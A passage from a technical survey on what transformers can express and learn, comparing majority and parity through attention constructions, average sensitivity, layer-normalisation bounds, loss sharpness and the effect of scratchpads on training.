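The head returns this sum divided by 7, but another head can supply the 7. Since 1190 = 2 × 5 × 7 × 17, the prime factors of the denominator identify exactly which bits were ones. One vector now holds the whole input, so the next function can map it to any answer. A function that outputs a single yes or no is always size-preserving, even if no program computes it.

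Floats alone do not prevent this. If the embedding at position $i$ may be $2^{i-1}$, a number $i$ bits long, the same string adds up to 1 + 4 + 8 + 64 = 77, which again encodes every bit. The TC0 bound therefore needs embeddings of about $\log i$ bits as well as power-of-two denominators. Merrill and colleagues regard the prime-number network as unnatural and the float version as the better model of real transformers, which seems right. But whether transformers can compute anything or are confined to TC0 depends on the assumptions made about numbers.

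### The price of imitating saturated attention with softmax

Majority is unusually cheap for softmax because every position ties. A head that has to average over only some positions must suppress the rest. Suppose the tied positions lead all others by a margin of at least $\delta$, and the network multiplies every score by $\alpha$. Together, the other positions then get less than $n e^{-\alpha\delta}$ of the weight. To keep that below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to take

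$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\delta} \ln \frac{n}{\varepsilon}$$

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) states the result in this form, with parameters whose size grows polynomially in $1/\delta$, $\log n$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For a margin of 1 and an error of 0.01, the factor is about 11.5 at a thousand positions and 18.4 at a million. The factor grows slowly with length but quickly as the margin shrinks, and a margin of 0.01 makes both values a hundred times larger.

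Their hand-built network writes out a search on a scratchpad to decide whether logical formulas with up to 20 variables have a solution. On the hardest test sets, where solvable and unsolvable formulas differ by a single symbol, it made no mistakes once the scaling factor reached 17.5. With smaller factors, accuracy was lower on formulas with more variables.

In a deep network, the error from one layer enters the next, where the large factor magnifies it. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, bounded the total error across layers and found that a factor of order $\frac{1}{\delta}\log\frac{n x}{\delta}$ still suffices, where $x$ is the largest number in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). The hidden constant grows exponentially with depth. In the published constructions they reviewed, the margin typically shrinks with input length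 $n$ like $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or $1/n^3$, so the factor has to grow at least in proportion to $n$. A network with fixed parameters and ordinary softmax cannot provide such a factor unless something else in it, such as the positional encoding, grows with the length.

### What training finds

Merrill and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on majority, drawing the length of each training string from a binomial distribution with $n = 100$, so that strings averaged 50 bits. They tested on strings averaging from 50 to 250 bits. The networks learned the task and generalized to longer strings, but how well they did depended on the positional encoding. The network with no encoding did best, the one with a learned vector for each position came next, and the one with the original transformer's sine-and-cosine encoding did worst. Majority doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so the network has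 to learn to ignore any positional signal.

They published these accuracies as curves. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* reports exact figures from experiments on a very small network with one head, no positional encoding and eight hidden units in the feed-forward block. Its scores are also multiplied by $\log n$. Each row of the table averages the results of 20 random starts.

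| Longest training string | Test length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 111 | 83.8% |
| 21 | 211 | 91.3% |
| 31 | 311 | 87.1% |
| 41 | 411 | 88.5% |
| 51 | 511 | 82.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the networks learned something general, though not an exact solution. Adding a sine and cosine of the position made no consistent difference here. Averaged over the longer test lengths, it helped networks trained up to length 11 or 51 and slightly hurt the others.

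The errors may come from a slightly misplaced threshold. With perfectly uniform attention, a network that outputs yes when the fraction of ones exceeds any number between 0.490 and 0.510 is right on every string of up to 51 bits, so training barely constrains the threshold within that range. At length 511, a threshold of 0.5098 is wrong on strings with 256 to 260 ones, which make up about 17% of random strings. A network with perfect training accuracy could therefore fall to 83%.

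Attention need not be uniform, either. Suppose each one gets $\Gamma$ times the weight of each zero. With $k$ ones, the weight on ones is

$$\frac{\Gamma k}{\Gamma k + (n - k)}$$

which still rises with $k$, and the correct threshold is $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$ at every length. So a lopsided head can solve majority too, provided $\Gamma$ stays fixed. But multiplying scores by $\log n$ makes $\Gamma$ grow with length. If the scores of ones and zeros differ by only 0.01 before the multiplication, a threshold that is exactly right at length 51 costs about ten percentage points at length 511. Both effects are probably at work in the table, since a mean of 82.6% is slightly below what threshold errors under uniform attention could produce by themselves.

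By the same formula, seven-bit strings with three and four ones give outputs 0.143 apart at $\Gamma = 1$ but only 0.004 apart at $\Gamma = e^5$, a score difference of 5. If parameter growth kept widening the score difference, the head would eventually attend only to ones and give the same output for every string that contains a one. Saturation therefore preserves a majority solution only if the scores tie exactly, and softmax tends to separate tied scores, as Varre and colleagues showed for a simpler task. Good accuracy on majority means that training kept the weights close enough to equal for the head to count, though not necessarily equal.

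### What the success supports

The experiments count strongly against hard attention as a model of trained transformers. According to theories built on hard attention, transformers cannot compute majority, but a one-layer transformer learns it. In a wider test, Altabaa and colleagues also found that small transformers learned majority and stayed accurate on longer strings. The result fits the conjecture that transformers learn the tasks that saturated networks can solve, but supports it only weakly, because ordinary softmax attention solves majority without saturation.

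In the other direction, *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) derives lower bounds on the error of any differentiable model that learns majority by gradient descent, including a simplified transformer, even with exponentially many samples. Majority is easy for attention because the output of a head without positional encoding depends only on the proportion of ones, so the model has to learn only a single threshold. An argument that covers every differentiable model cannot use this property. Whatever the theorem's exact setting, it cannot mean that transformers in general fail at majority, since the trained networks above do far better than chance on strings ten times longer than any in their training data.

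The TC0 bound doesn't explain the success either, since an upper bound only rules tasks out. Parity is also in TC0, but in the experiments that Strobl and colleagues survey, transformers learned majority and not parity. In the model of Merrill and colleagues, the two tasks are equally easy. For parity, the same averaging head supplies the fraction of ones, another head supplies the length, and the final function checks whether the count is odd instead of whether it exceeds half the length. The theorem allows the final function to be any size-preserving function, but a real feed-forward block has to build it from a fixed number of bends. As the number of ones rises from 0 to $n$, the answer to majority changes once and the answer to parity changes $n$ times.

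## Parity: exact solutions exist and training misses them

Flipping one bit of a string always changes its parity, but it changes the majority only when ones and zeros are almost balanced. *Average sensitivity* puts a number on this difference. For a yes-or-no function $f$ on strings of $n$ bits, it is the number of positions where a flip would change the answer, averaged over all $2^n$ strings:

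$$\text{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}$$

Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is $n$, the largest possible value. For "return the first bit", only flipping the first bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is 1. Majority lies in between. With seven bits, a flip can change the majority only if the string has three or four ones. There are 70 such strings out of 128, and four flips change the answer in each, so the average is 280/128, or about 2.2. As strings get longer, the share of nearly balanced ones shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, but about half the flips change the answer in each of them, so the average grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

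| Task | 7 bits | 101 bits | 1,001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 7 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Majority | 2.2 | 8.0 | 25.3 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### How far one flipped bit can move the output

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first proofs that attention has trouble with parity. One result is that no hard-attention transformer computes parity at every length. Fixing a small share of the input bits in the right way determines where the heads attend, layer by layer, until the output depends on only a bounded number of the bits that remain free, whereas parity depends on all of them.

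Soft attention gives every position some weight, so this argument fails. Hahn proved the bound mentioned earlier for this case: changing one of $n$ symbols moves the output by at most order $1/n$. If every attention score lies between $-B$ and $B$, no position can get more than $e^{2B}/n$ of the weight, so after one layer a changed symbol has moved the vectors at the other positions by order $1/n$. The next layer averages over those slightly changed vectors and the vector at the changed position, which may have changed a lot but gets a weight of order $1/n$. The resulting change is again of order $1/n$, and a fixed number of layers only changes the constant. A recurrent network avoids this limit because it can keep the parity so far in memory and flip it at each 1, so changing a single bit reverses its final state however long the string is.

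Hahn concluded that attention cannot model parity unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input length. For soft attention, the proof limits confidence but not accuracy. It shows that a network of fixed size gives nearly the same probability to two long strings that differ in one bit, so its loss approaches that of guessing. The network could still classify every string correctly, for example by assigning a 0.5001 probability of being odd to every odd string and 0.4999 to every even one. Hahn acknowledged this gap and noted that proving limits on accuracy for a related task, evaluating logical formulas, would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

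The $1/n$ bound also applies to returning the first bit, which is much easier to learn, so the bound can't fully explain why transformers fail at parity.

### An exact two-layer solution

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a soft-attention transformer that computes parity correctly for every string. It has two layers and nine-dimensional vectors. The network gives its answer at position 0, which holds an extra marker token. Let $n$ be the length of the string including this marker, and let $k$ be the number of ones.

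1. Each position $i$ starts with flags for its symbol, the fraction $i/n$, and a sign that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.
2. A first-layer head with equal scores averages the flags, as in the majority construction. This gives every position $k/n$ and also $1/n$, the share of positions that hold the marker.
3. The feed-forward block at position $i$ computes
$$\tfrac{1}{n}\big[\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)\big]$$
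which is $1/n$ if $i = k$ and 0 everywhere else. Position number $k$ now carries a signal, whichever bit stands there.
4. In the second layer, two heads at the marker collect this signal. One gives odd positions a score of $c$ and even positions $-c$. The other does the opposite, and its output counts as negative. The sum is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even.
5. A sigmoid turns the sum into a probability, and anything above one half means "odd".

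For the string 1011001, $n$ is 8 and $k$ is 4, so position 4 carries the signal 1/8. With $c = 1$, the first head gives that position a weight of 0.030 and the second a weight of 0.220. The sum is (0.030 − 0.220)/8, or about −0.024, and the output probability is 0.494, so the answer is "even". If the last bit changes to 0, the probability becomes 0.506.

For even $n$ the sum is exactly

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

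so the margin shrinks even faster than Hahn's bound requires. On a string of 999 bits the two possible outputs are about 0.5000004 and 0.4999996. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found perfect accuracy on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits.

None of this needs layer normalisation, which only raises the confidence. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the confidence no longer fades with length, but it still does with the positive $\varepsilon$ used in real implementations.

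The construction also stays correct under saturation. As $c$ grows, $\tanh c$ approaches 1, and the two second-layer heads become plain averages over the odd and the even positions.

### How many layers parity needs

The weak point of the two-layer solution is the fraction $i/n$, since the positional encoding has to know how long the input is. A language model with a causal mask doesn't know that at most positions. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, reviewed the constructions that followed, including one from 2025 by Kozachinskiy and Steifer and one from *The Transformer Cookbook*, and added their own. Each of them needs something unusual:

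| Construction | Layers | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | A positional encoding that depends on the input length |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | No causal mask, and an encoding with no known limit on its growth |
| *The Transformer Cookbook* | 2 | Hard attention, and layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$ |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | An encoding that grows like a power of the position |

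They also proved that one layer is never enough, so two is the minimum. In a one-layer network, only the attention of the last position matters. If the last bit is fixed, every other position contributes a term to the weighted average that depends only on its own bit $x_i$, so the term has the form $(1 - x_i)a_i + x_i b_i$. Each head's output is therefore a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The feed-forward block and the final comparison combine a fixed number of such ratios, and a classical theorem of logic lets us rewrite the whole test as a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree.

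The answer can change only when one of these polynomials changes sign. By a 2014 theorem of Kane, the sign of a fixed-degree polynomial in $n$ bits has an average sensitivity of at most $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$. The same bound therefore holds for a one-layer transformer, while parity has an average sensitivity of $n$. Majority, which one layer can compute, shows that the bound is nearly tight. The proof holds for unlimited precision and any positional encoding, including one that depends on the length. It does not rule out a large enough one-layer network that stores all the answers for a single short length.

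The argument does not apply to a second layer, because its attention scores can depend on what the first layer computed. The construction above uses this dependence when the feed-forward block marks position $k$ so that the next layer can attend to it.

The four-layer network by Kozachinskiy and colleagues also finds position $k$, but with much sharper attention. The feed-forward block of the first layer splits the string into a fixed even number of interleaved strings and adds a one to each. Since the number of strings is even, the extra ones cancel out, and each string now has at least one 1 but few compared with its length. Three layers then find the parity of all these strings in parallel:

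- The first gives each one a weight of 1 and each zero a weight of $\alpha/n$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant. The resulting average depends on $1/k$.
- The second turns that average into a number of order $n^{10}$, using values $i^{10}$ and weights that are powers of $i$.
- The third uses this large number to give position $k$ a score that leads every other by at least order $n^6$. The value at position $i$ is $(-1)^i$, so the output is close to +1 for even $k$ and −1 for odd $k$.

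The last feed-forward block combines the separate parities into one. The outputs do not shrink as the input gets longer, and the network uses no layer normalisation. Hahn's bound does not apply because it requires bounded attention scores, and the scores here grow with input length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues call the encoding polynomially bounded and suitable for inputs of practical length. That is fair in comparison with an encoding that has no known bound, but $i^{10}$ at position 1,000 is $10^{30}$, while the sines and cosines of the original transformer stay between −1 and 1. The network shows that attention can express parity, but training seems unlikely to find anything like it.

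### What training finds

Chiang and Cholak gave training a good chance. They used the same number of layers and heads as in their exact solution, the same positional encoding, and vectors of 16 numbers instead of nine. The transformers did not learn parity, and many other settings did not help. They then varied one parameter of the exact solution, the one that scales $k/n$, whose correct value is 1. If it is 1.02, the network treats a string with 50 ones as if it had 51, and the answer flips. The loss oscillates so fast around the correct value that a small error in this parameter is hard to repair by gradient descent. (This is one case of the broader loss-landscape explanation, according to which a highly sensitive function has only sharp, isolated minima.)

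Gradient descent can learn parity in other architectures. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reported that an ordinary feed-forward network with random starting parameters could learn it at a fixed length. Recurrent networks do better still. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, found that transformers consistently failed to learn parity or to generalise on it, while very small LSTMs made no errors. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, found the same difference in a wider comparison, where recurrent networks solved the tasks that a finite automaton can solve, including parity, and transformers failed on tasks of this kind.

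These comparisons leave open whether transformers fail only on longer strings or also on the strings they train on. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on the parity of eight-bit strings. The largest training set had 65,536 examples. Only 256 different eight-bit strings exist, so each one appeared about 2,000 times over the run. Across five random starts, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%.

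The upper figure is only slightly better than guessing. A network that answered "odd" when a string has at most three ones and "even" otherwise would be right on 163 of the 256 strings, or 63.7%. None of the five runs did as well as this single cutoff on the number of ones. Such cutoffs become less accurate as strings get longer, and at 256 bits the best one is right only 52.5% of the time.

A network of this size has more than enough parameters to store 256 answers, so expressivity can't explain the result. Each run took 2,048 steps at one learning rate, and a longer or better-tuned run might eventually fit such a small set. But the same design learned majority up to 256 bits with the same amount of training. Altabaa and colleagues separately trained 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding on lengths 8 to 32, and none solved parity up to length 256.

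The difficulty seems to come from the number of bits the answer depends on. The same four-layer transformers learned the parity of two or three fixed positions without being told which ones, a function whose average sensitivity is 2 or 3 at any input length. But at each length from 64 bits upwards, at most one of 25 runs succeeded.

Parity is also a counterexample to the second half of the conjecture about saturated capacity, that training learns the tasks saturated transformers can solve. Chiang and Cholak's exact solution still works when its attention is saturated, but training doesn't find it or any other exact solution.

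### One label per string or one per position

A report that some network fits parity at its training length need not conflict with these failures, because there are two ways to set the task. Altabaa and colleagues scored only the last token, so each string came with one label. The alternative is to ask for the parity so far at every position. For 1011001 the labels are then 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, and each one follows from the label before it and the current bit:

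$$y_t = y_{t-1} \oplus x_t$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two is 1.

With only a final label, the network has almost no useful signal to start learning from. Any rule that ignores even one bit is right exactly half the time, so a network that correctly combines seven of the eight bits does no better than guessing. With a label at every position, the first label is just the first bit, the second depends on two bits, and the label at position $t$ has an average sensitivity of $t$. The easy labels give the network useful gradients from the start, and it can build on them to learn the later ones.

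Scores on the two versions are also hard to compare. A network that gets the first three of eight labels right and guesses the rest averages about 69% accuracy across positions, but gets the final label right only half the time.

Parity can be very easy to learn when every position has a label. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) trained a neural cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same learned local rule, on 16-bit strings. It had a few dozen parameters, learned the task in about 900 training steps, and was right at every position on every test string, including ten strings of 100,000 bits and one of a million. But it had much more help than the extra labels. It was trained on single update steps from random states, so the rule only had to combine the current bit with the neighbouring cell's answer. At test time, the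 automaton ran for one more update step than the string had bits, which a transformer with four layers cannot do.

The nearest evidence for transformers comes from another task. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers could not learn to check whether a given link appears in a list of links when only the final answer had a label. When they labelled every link in the list and also moved the question to the front, the task became learnable at every size except one. They did not try the denser labels on parity. Training the same transformer on the same parity strings, once with each kind of label, would show how much of the failure comes from supervision.

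Denser labels may help the network fit the training lengths more than they help it with longer strings. They make training easier but don't add layers, so the network still has to produce the hundredth label in four rounds without access to the ninety-ninth. A scratchpad removes this restriction by letting the network read earlier labels as it writes later ones.

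## Why training misses parity: sensitivity and the size of solution regions

Chiang and Cholak's exact parity network starts to give wrong answers when one of its parameters is off by 2%. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a tiny random change to the parameters of any confident parity network ruins its answers on sufficiently long inputs, if the network is wide enough for its depth. Every such solution is therefore at a sharp minimum of the loss. The proof starts from layer normalisation.

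### How much layer normalisation has to amplify

At position $i$, layer normalisation multiplies differences within the vector by

$$N_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{var} + \varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the factor is 1 for the vector (3, 1) and 100 for (2.01, 1.99). Hahn and Rofin take the largest factor at any position in each layer, add 1 for technical reasons, and multiply the results over all $L$ layers:

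$$\text{Blowup}(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \Big(1 + \max_i N_i^{(k)}(x)\Big)$$

Without amplification and with bounded parameters, Hahn's $1/n$ limit on the effect of one flipped bit applies. A network that outputs 1 for even strings and −1 for odd ones has to move by 2 at every flip. Either large parameters or layer normalisation must make up the difference, and the bound says by how much:

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

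The average runs over uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, $H$ is the number of heads, and $C$ depends on the size of the parameters and embeddings but not on $n$. Average sensitivity here is computed from the numerical output. Each bit flip contributes a quarter of the squared change in output, so a flip that moves the output between −1 and 1 contributes 1. Chiang and Cholak's network without layer normalisation doesn't violate the bound, because flips barely change its output and its sensitivity by this measure is close to zero.

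The table gives the first term on the right-hand side for three tasks.

| Task | 101 bits | 1,001 bits | 1,000,001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 4.7 | 12.0 | 269 |
| Majority | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| First bit | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

In the table, only the value for parity grows with $n$. If the parameters stay fixed, the expected squared blowup for parity must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. For majority, the average need not grow, but flipping any one of about $n/2$ bits in a nearly balanced string changes the answer, so either that string or its neighbours need a blowup of roughly $n^{1/4}$.

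The four-layer parity network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues shows why the assumption of fixed parameters matters. It works without layer normalisation because its positional encodings grow with input length, so $C$ grows with $n$ and satisfies the bound.

### Why small changes to the parameters ruin the network

Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness by adding a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ to the parameters $\theta$ and recording how much the output changes:

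$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho}\,\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

Their theorem covers transformers whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and whose vectors have more than $12L$ entries. The original transformer, with 512 entries and six layers, easily meets this condition. For such a network,

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\,\liminf_{n \to \infty} L_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty}\frac{\text{as}_n(T_\theta)}{2n} \;-\; L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

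The factor 2 disappears if the outputs are exactly ±1. For parity in a wide network, the bound is then close to 1, which is also the change that would result if every output collapsed to zero. For majority, $\text{as}_n/n$ goes to zero, so the theorem predicts no sharpness.

The proof has three steps:

1. A large amplification requires a vector whose $d$ entries are almost equal. A random change to the bias that the feed-forward block adds just before normalisation shifts all these vectors, and in many dimensions it hardly ever leaves one with nearly equal entries. With high probability, the blowup of the changed network is at most of order $n^{3L/d}$, both on a given string and on all its one-flip neighbours.
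2. Together with the bound above, this limits the sensitivity of the changed network to about $n^{1/2 + 6L/d}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent is below 1 exactly when $d > 12L$, which is where the width condition comes from.
3. Two functions with very different average sensitivities must give different outputs on many strings. The changed network has a sensitivity far below $n$, so it can't still be computing parity.

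The theorem applies to encoders and uniformly random strings. It takes length to infinity before taking the size of the parameter change to zero, so it implies that no size of change is safe at every length. At any one length, a small enough change may still be harmless.

### Sharpness in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin then trained two-layer encoders with 128-dimensional vectors on parity, majority, the first bit and a fourth task, computing the mean of the bits. They trained each encoder on strings of a single length between 4 and 30 bits, with ten random starts per task and length. To measure sharpness, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the parameters.

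| Task | Rise in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| First bit | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the bits | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

Sharpness rose about 28 times faster for parity than for majority, and for parity it was already near the theoretical limit of 1 at around 30 bits. On much longer strings, where training parity was not feasible, the sharpness of tiny four-dimensional networks also rose for majority but barely rose for the first-bit function.

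These networks did learn parity at their training length. In the average over 39 successful runs at 25 bits, the loss drops suddenly to zero just as the sharpness rises steeply. Each run saw at most 10.2 million of the 33.6 million possible strings (10,000 steps of 1,024 strings), so it cannot simply have stored all the answers. But Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so these results don't show how often training succeeds.

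After the drop, weight decay gradually shrank the parameters, and the blowup rose exponentially to compensate, as the bound requires. Training for 100,000 steps without weight decay gave a less sharp solution, but it was still much sharper than those for the low-sensitivity tasks. Weight decay limits the norm growth that drives saturation, but for parity it does so by making the network rely more on layer normalisation.

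Another experiment tested whether transformers favour low sensitivity when many functions fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin labelled all 1,024 ten-bit strings at random and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The functions that the trained networks computed over all the strings had lower average sensitivity than the original random functions, and sensitivity was lower when there were fewer training strings. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings were also less sharp when they fitted these learned functions than when they fitted the originals.

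### Why the obstacle disappears with a scratchpad

A scratchpad helps with parity because it lowers the sensitivity of what the network has to compute at each step. Circuit classes do not explain the benefit, because parity is already in TC0. If the network writes out the running parities, each new one depends only on the previous one and the next input bit. The average sensitivity of a step is therefore 2 at any length, and the theorem no longer predicts a sharp minimum. Hahn and Rofin trained a small encoder-decoder transformer this way, and its sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

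A scratchpad much shorter than the input probably isn't enough for parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with hard attention, the scratchpad for parity must grow in proportion to the input. The proof works by fixing a fraction of the input bits so that every vector in the network depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. If the scratchpad is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits for each written symbol determines the whole scratchpad, including the answer. Many input bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the network's answer.

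Soft attention can express parity without a scratchpad, so the theorem doesn't carry over to real transformers. Experiments show a similar pattern, though. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on lengths from 1 to 500 and had them write only every $k$-th running parity. This worked up to a $k$ of about 3, when each step combines three new bits with the previous result. Scratchpads filled with meaningless dots helped much less, even when they were much longer than the input. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the intermediate results rather than the extra passes through the network.

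Intermediate results also strengthen the training signal. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. Any two different subsets have parities that agree on exactly half of all strings. If the target is one of $|\mathcal{H}|$ such parities and $F$ bounds the size of the model's gradients, then the gradient of the loss varies between targets by at most

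$$\text{Var} \le \frac{F^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

There are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 32 of 64 bits. The part of the gradient that depends on which choice is right is therefore typically smaller than $F$ divided by a billion, which is less than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Kim and Suzuki broke the parity into a tree of two-bit parities and included every intermediate result in the loss. They proved that a one-layer transformer can then learn any such parity in a single gradient step if training uses *teacher forcing*, in which each step receives the correct earlier results instead of the network's own. In experiments on 64-bit strings, training on the final answer alone stalled immediately. Adding the intermediate labels without teacher forcing lowered the loss on the early steps, but with 32 relevant bits the final answer was never more accurate than guessing.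 Training with teacher forcing solved the task, as did a method that held back later steps until the earlier ones worked.

In this proof, the network's feed-forward block already computes two-bit parities and its attention depends only on position, so training only has to learn which positions to attend to.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, went further and proved that the learned steps extend to longer inputs. Their tasks are chains such as "b = +a, c = −b", where finding the last value requires computing the parity of the number of minus signs. The network has no positional encoding and finds the relevant link by matching variable names. After gradient descent on chains of a fixed length, it solves chains of length $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the longest length the setting allows and $c$ is a constant between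 0 and 1.

The proof requires that exactly one action leads from any state to any other. Tracking a sign meets this condition, since the only actions are keeping it and flipping it. In tasks where many actions connect the same two states, such as shuffling five objects, some attention goes to irrelevant links, and the solution works only up to a constant multiple of the training length.

### Networks with random parameters

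Average sensitivity reduces a function to one number. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues instead use a *sensitivity profile*, which counts how many strings have each possible sensitivity. For seven bits, all 128 strings have sensitivity 7 under parity and sensitivity 1 under the first-bit task. Under majority, 58 strings have sensitivity 0 and 70 have sensitivity 4.

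If a network must answer with a margin, its output has to be above a fixed positive number $\xi$ or below $-\xi$. This excludes solutions whose confidence fades as inputs get longer. The results then depend on the constant $\varepsilon$ in layer normalisation.

When $\varepsilon$ is positive, the blowup is at most $(1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})^L$ at any length, so flipping one bit changes the output by at most order $1/n$. On long enough inputs, this change is too small to move the output from $-\xi$ to $\xi$, so the network gives the same answer to every string of the same length. This rules out parity, but it also rules out majority and every other function that isn't constant.

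**Zero $\varepsilon$.** The blowup has no upper limit, but large values require nearly equal entries, which random parameters rarely produce. On any given string, a random network therefore almost certainly ignores every single-bit flip once $n$ is large. Kövér and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, a network with vectors of size $D$ has at least

$$n^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings with sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large $n$.

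Parity has no such strings at any length, so the parameters that compute it with a margin at every length form a set of *measure zero*. Such a set takes up no volume in the parameter space, as a line takes up no area in a plane. This is not simply because low-sensitivity functions are more common, since a function chosen at random has at least one string with sensitivity zero only about 63% of the time, while a random transformer has many with probability 1.

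In experiments on strings of 100 bits, Kövér and colleagues drew 500 random transformers for each of four initialization methods. With every method, the great majority of strings had a sensitivity at or near zero. All the networks trained on majority and on the first bit learned their tasks perfectly. After training on parity, some strings had higher sensitivity, but no network reached the correct sensitivity profile. The networks used a small positive $\varepsilon$, so the experiments do not directly test the theorem for $\varepsilon = 0$.

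### What the arguments say about training

Gradient descent often reaches sets of measure zero, which a random draw of parameters would never hit. For example, the loss $(w-1)^2$ has a single solution, $w = 1$, and gradient descent approaches it without difficulty. Kövér and colleagues reply that a Bayesian learner could never reach such a set, because it only reweights its random starting distribution, and that related work finds that how trained networks generalise is closely tied to the random starting point. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian.

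Gradient descent only gets close to $w = 1$. That is good enough for most tasks, but for a sensitive function any remaining error matters once the input is long enough. The theorem also rules out the first-bit task, which shows that the measure-zero result concerns only long inputs.

They also conjecture that the parameters computing majority with a margin have positive volume, which would explain why training finds them. The conjecture seems doubtful if one parameter setting has to work at every length, because a small change to a bias moves the threshold, and any threshold other than one half fails on long enough strings.

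In these theorems, "sufficiently long" can mean extremely long. For the networks that Hahn and Rofin trained, with $D = 128$ and $L = 2$, the formula of Kövér and colleagues requires $n^{26.75}$ strings of sensitivity zero. Fewer strings than that exist at lengths below about 205 bits, so the theorem can't apply there. In Hahn and Rofin's bound, $C$ contains the factor $\exp(4d\,\|K^\top Q\|)$, where $Q$ and $K$ are the query and key matrices of the second layer. With $d = 128$ and a norm of 1, this factor is about $10^{222}$, so no realistic input is long enough for the bound to imply any blowup. The evidence for short strings is therefore the measured rise in sharpness between 4 and 30 bits, which the theorems explain only by analogy.

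Sharpness explains why networks fail on longer strings better than it explains why they fail to fit parity at the training length. When a network is trained only on 20-bit strings, nothing in the data corrects the small errors that flip answers at 200 bits. But Hahn and Rofin's networks did fit parity at up to 30 bits, so training can reach a sharp minimum. Sharpness also can't easily explain why Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed on eight-bit strings, where it is still moderate. Hahn and Rofin trained for about five times as many steps and on about twenty times as many examples, all of one length, and those differences more likely explain the failure.

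At greater lengths, the weak gradient signal is a better explanation for failure to fit. Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on the parity of 5, 10, 20 or 50 particular bits out of 100, and the results were similar to those for full parity. A five-bit parity has an average sensitivity of only 5 at any length, so Hahn and Rofin's theorem predicts no sharp minimum. But training has to find the right five bits among about 75 million possible choices, compared with 100 for the first-bit task. The search argument is looser for full parity, because it assumes an unknown subset, and an architecture that treats all positions alike could in principle favour the parity of all of them.

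Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, tried to use sharpness to bound a transformer's error on unseen strings. Every function of $T$ bits is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits. They built a transformer by hand for sums of $\omega$ parities of $D$ bits each and showed that its sharpness is at most of order $\omega D^3$. They then assumed that training finds a solution that fits all its examples and is no sharper and no larger in norm than this one, which let them bound the error on new strings using PAC-Bayes theory. For parity, the bound grows at least exponentially with $T$ if the network answers in one pass. With a scratchpad, it is $T$ times the bound for a single two-bit step.

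The assumption held for degrees up to $D = 5$, with trained networks having roughly a hundredth of the sharpness and norm of the hand-built ones. It could not be checked at higher degrees because training did not converge, and parity over long strings has a far higher degree. The result also starts from a network that already fits its training data, so it doesn't show whether training reaches such a network. An exponentially large upper limit on the error gives no useful guarantee, but it doesn't prove that a one-pass network fails.

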